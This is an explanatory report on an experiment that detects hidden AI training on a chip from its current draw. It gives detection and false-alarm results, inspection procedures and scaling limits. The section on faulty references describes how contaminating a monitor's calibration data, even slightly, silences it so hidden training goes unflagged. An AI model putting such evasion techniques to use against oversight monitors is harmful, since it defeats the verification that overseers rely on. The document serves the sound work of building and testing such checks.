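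On the same test day, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of training into declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. Four were still running when their recording ended, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3 seconds. This excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on, probably from the previous episode. Kimpson counted those 47 as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

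The monitor still found all 188 episodes when Kimpson set the threshold to flag anywhere from 1% to 10% of the calibration windows, or changed the alarm rule to two windows out of three or five out of five.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only about 28 minutes, without a false alarm, and never processed prompts separately. With so little data, the true false-alarm rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a verifier monitoring just 50 chips would have to deal with about 136 a day.

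For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled examples of training and declared work from the same chip. It detected training nearly as well as the reference method, but raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation, while the reference method raised none. That difference is too small to rank the two methods. Recording the declared work on the monitored chip may therefore matter more than leaving training out of the examples. The reference method's practical advantage is that the verifier can build the check without first collecting examples of training.

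### Why the reference decides the result

Kimpson then repeated the test with faulty references:

| What the reference contained | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| All declared work in the model; text generation and idling in the threshold set | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm, while idle |
| Text generation only, in both parts | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
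| Text generation in the model; text generation and idling in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| All declared work in the model, plus about 7% training | A full training run went unflagged | No increase in flagged windows |

The monitor treats a job as undeclared if the job is missing from both parts. For example, the check flagged every window of prompt processing when Kimpson left that step out of the model. The monitor is useless until somebody corrects the reference, but the constant alarms make the mistake obvious.

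A monitor that fails to raise an alarm is more dangerous. In the third row, the model was fitted without data from idle chips, so it gave idle windows very high scores. Idle windows made up half of the threshold set, and the rule allows only 5% of that set to exceed the threshold. This raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores for both idling and AI training. An inspector watching for alarms would have seen no difference between this monitor and the working one.

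A small amount of training in the threshold set has the same effect. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 calibration windows, the check missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Training in the first part of the reference instead causes the model to treat it as normal. Adding about four minutes of training to the 57 minutes of declared work made the check miss a full training run from another day. The check still detected a lighter form of training that changes only a small part of the model.

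An operator could contaminate a reference deliberately, but an innocent mistake could also stop the monitor from raising alarms. The reference in the third row contained no training, and was faulty only because different lists of jobs were used for the two parts.

### Recording and testing the reference

The verifier has to witness the recording and make sure the chip does only the declared work. An inspector who reads the declared program also has to check that no second program is running on the same chip, since re-running the declared work would not reveal one. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that runs.

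Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware instead. That would take the reference out of the operator's control, but the recordings would have to match the operator's chips closely enough to avoid constant false alarms. Kimpson did not test whether recordings from one card match another, because the reference and the monitored work came from the same card.

The recording should also cover several days. In a small additional test, Kimpson made references from text-generation runs on three different days, each from ten windows spread over about four minutes of one run. On average, these short references flagged 29% of the text generation from the other days, compared with 11% of the rest of their own run. This shows that the current can change from one day to the next even when the job stays the same. The 29% doesn't predict the rate for a full reference,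 because the references in this test were much shorter and used a different threshold rule.

The full reference, which combined several days, was much more stable for text generation. It flagged only 5 of 850 windows across five runs, each the first window of its run. Three of those runs were part of the reference, which made the test easier. Results for idling varied more, with 9% of windows flagged on the calibration day and 0.1% the day before. All of these recordings come from a short period, so they do not show how often a verifier would have to renew the reference as cooling, drivers and serving software change over months.

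Once the monitor is running, the verifier should test it regularly with known training. The silenced monitor in the third row flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while the working one flagged all of them, so a single short test would have exposed the fault. To check whether the monitor raises too many false alarms, the verifier also needs fresh recordings of every declared job that are kept out of the reference.

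Ordinary training alone is too easy a test. After Kimpson added the 90 seconds of training to the threshold set, the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the run that looked most like declared work. The verifier should therefore include test runs as similar to declared work as the hidden training it is worried about. This brings back some of the difficulty the method was supposed to avoid, because the verifier still needs examples of hidden training to find out whether the check works, even though it can build the check without them.

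### What an alarm means

An alarm indicates that the chip ran something unlike the declared work, which may or may not have been training. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a verifier could not tell them apart by score. The check also flagged a run that discarded every training update and so never changed the model.

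Nuclear inspectors already work with evidence of this kind. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that "might result from diversion of nuclear material" or from misuse of the items under inspection. The term also covers other problems that keep the agency from reaching a conclusion. Inspectors may find an innocent cause for an inconsistency in a facility's records, but the inconsistency becomes more serious if they cannot resolve it.

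An alarm might come from a software update, a new model, a mistake in the declaration or a forbidden training run. The verifier would first ask the operator for an explanation. If the explanation was inadequate, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors review the code again and decide whether the operator had broken the agreement or the reference needed to be recorded again. They leave open how much access inspectors should have at that point and how often inspectors could demand it.

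The agreement would have to require the operator to declare every job. Otherwise, the operator could respond to any alarm by attributing it to a permitted program that it had not declared. The rule would make any undeclared work a violation, so the verifier could ask about it without first showing that it was training.

### From one chip to a busy data center

Kimpson's declared work came from one small model on one card. A commercial site may serve dozens of models, each with its own mix of long and short prompts, busy and quiet periods, and software versions. Scher and Thiergart do not know how finely a verifier would have to divide this work. For example, the same model might need separate recordings for running on 16 chips and on 128.

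Nobody has measured how much work this would take. Kimpson recorded each declared job for about 14 minutes per run. If a site had 100 declared jobs and each needed a recording of that length on three different days, inspectors would have to witness about 70 hours of recording, and more if the site used several types of chip. They would also have to return whenever the operator changed a model or software in a way that altered the current. At a company that updates its services every week, temporary access to the code could become nearly permanent.

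A larger reference could also weaken the check, because each new job widens the range of current that the model classifies as normal. The margin was already small with three jobs. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, which slightly overlaps the range for training. The hidden run that looked most like declared work never scored below 0.658, while resampling the calibration recordings moved the threshold as high as 0.641. None of the disguises in the experiment was adapted to this check, and the experiment omitted the disguise that had reduced detection most in earlier studies.

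If an agreement allowed small training runs, the verifier would also have to record the runs the operator declared as permitted work. Kimpson's results with contaminated references suggest that the check might then accept forbidden training of the same kind, because the verifier cannot tell from one chip's current how many others are working on the same model. The method is therefore better suited to chips declared for inference only, though even there it could miss text generation for reinforcement learning.
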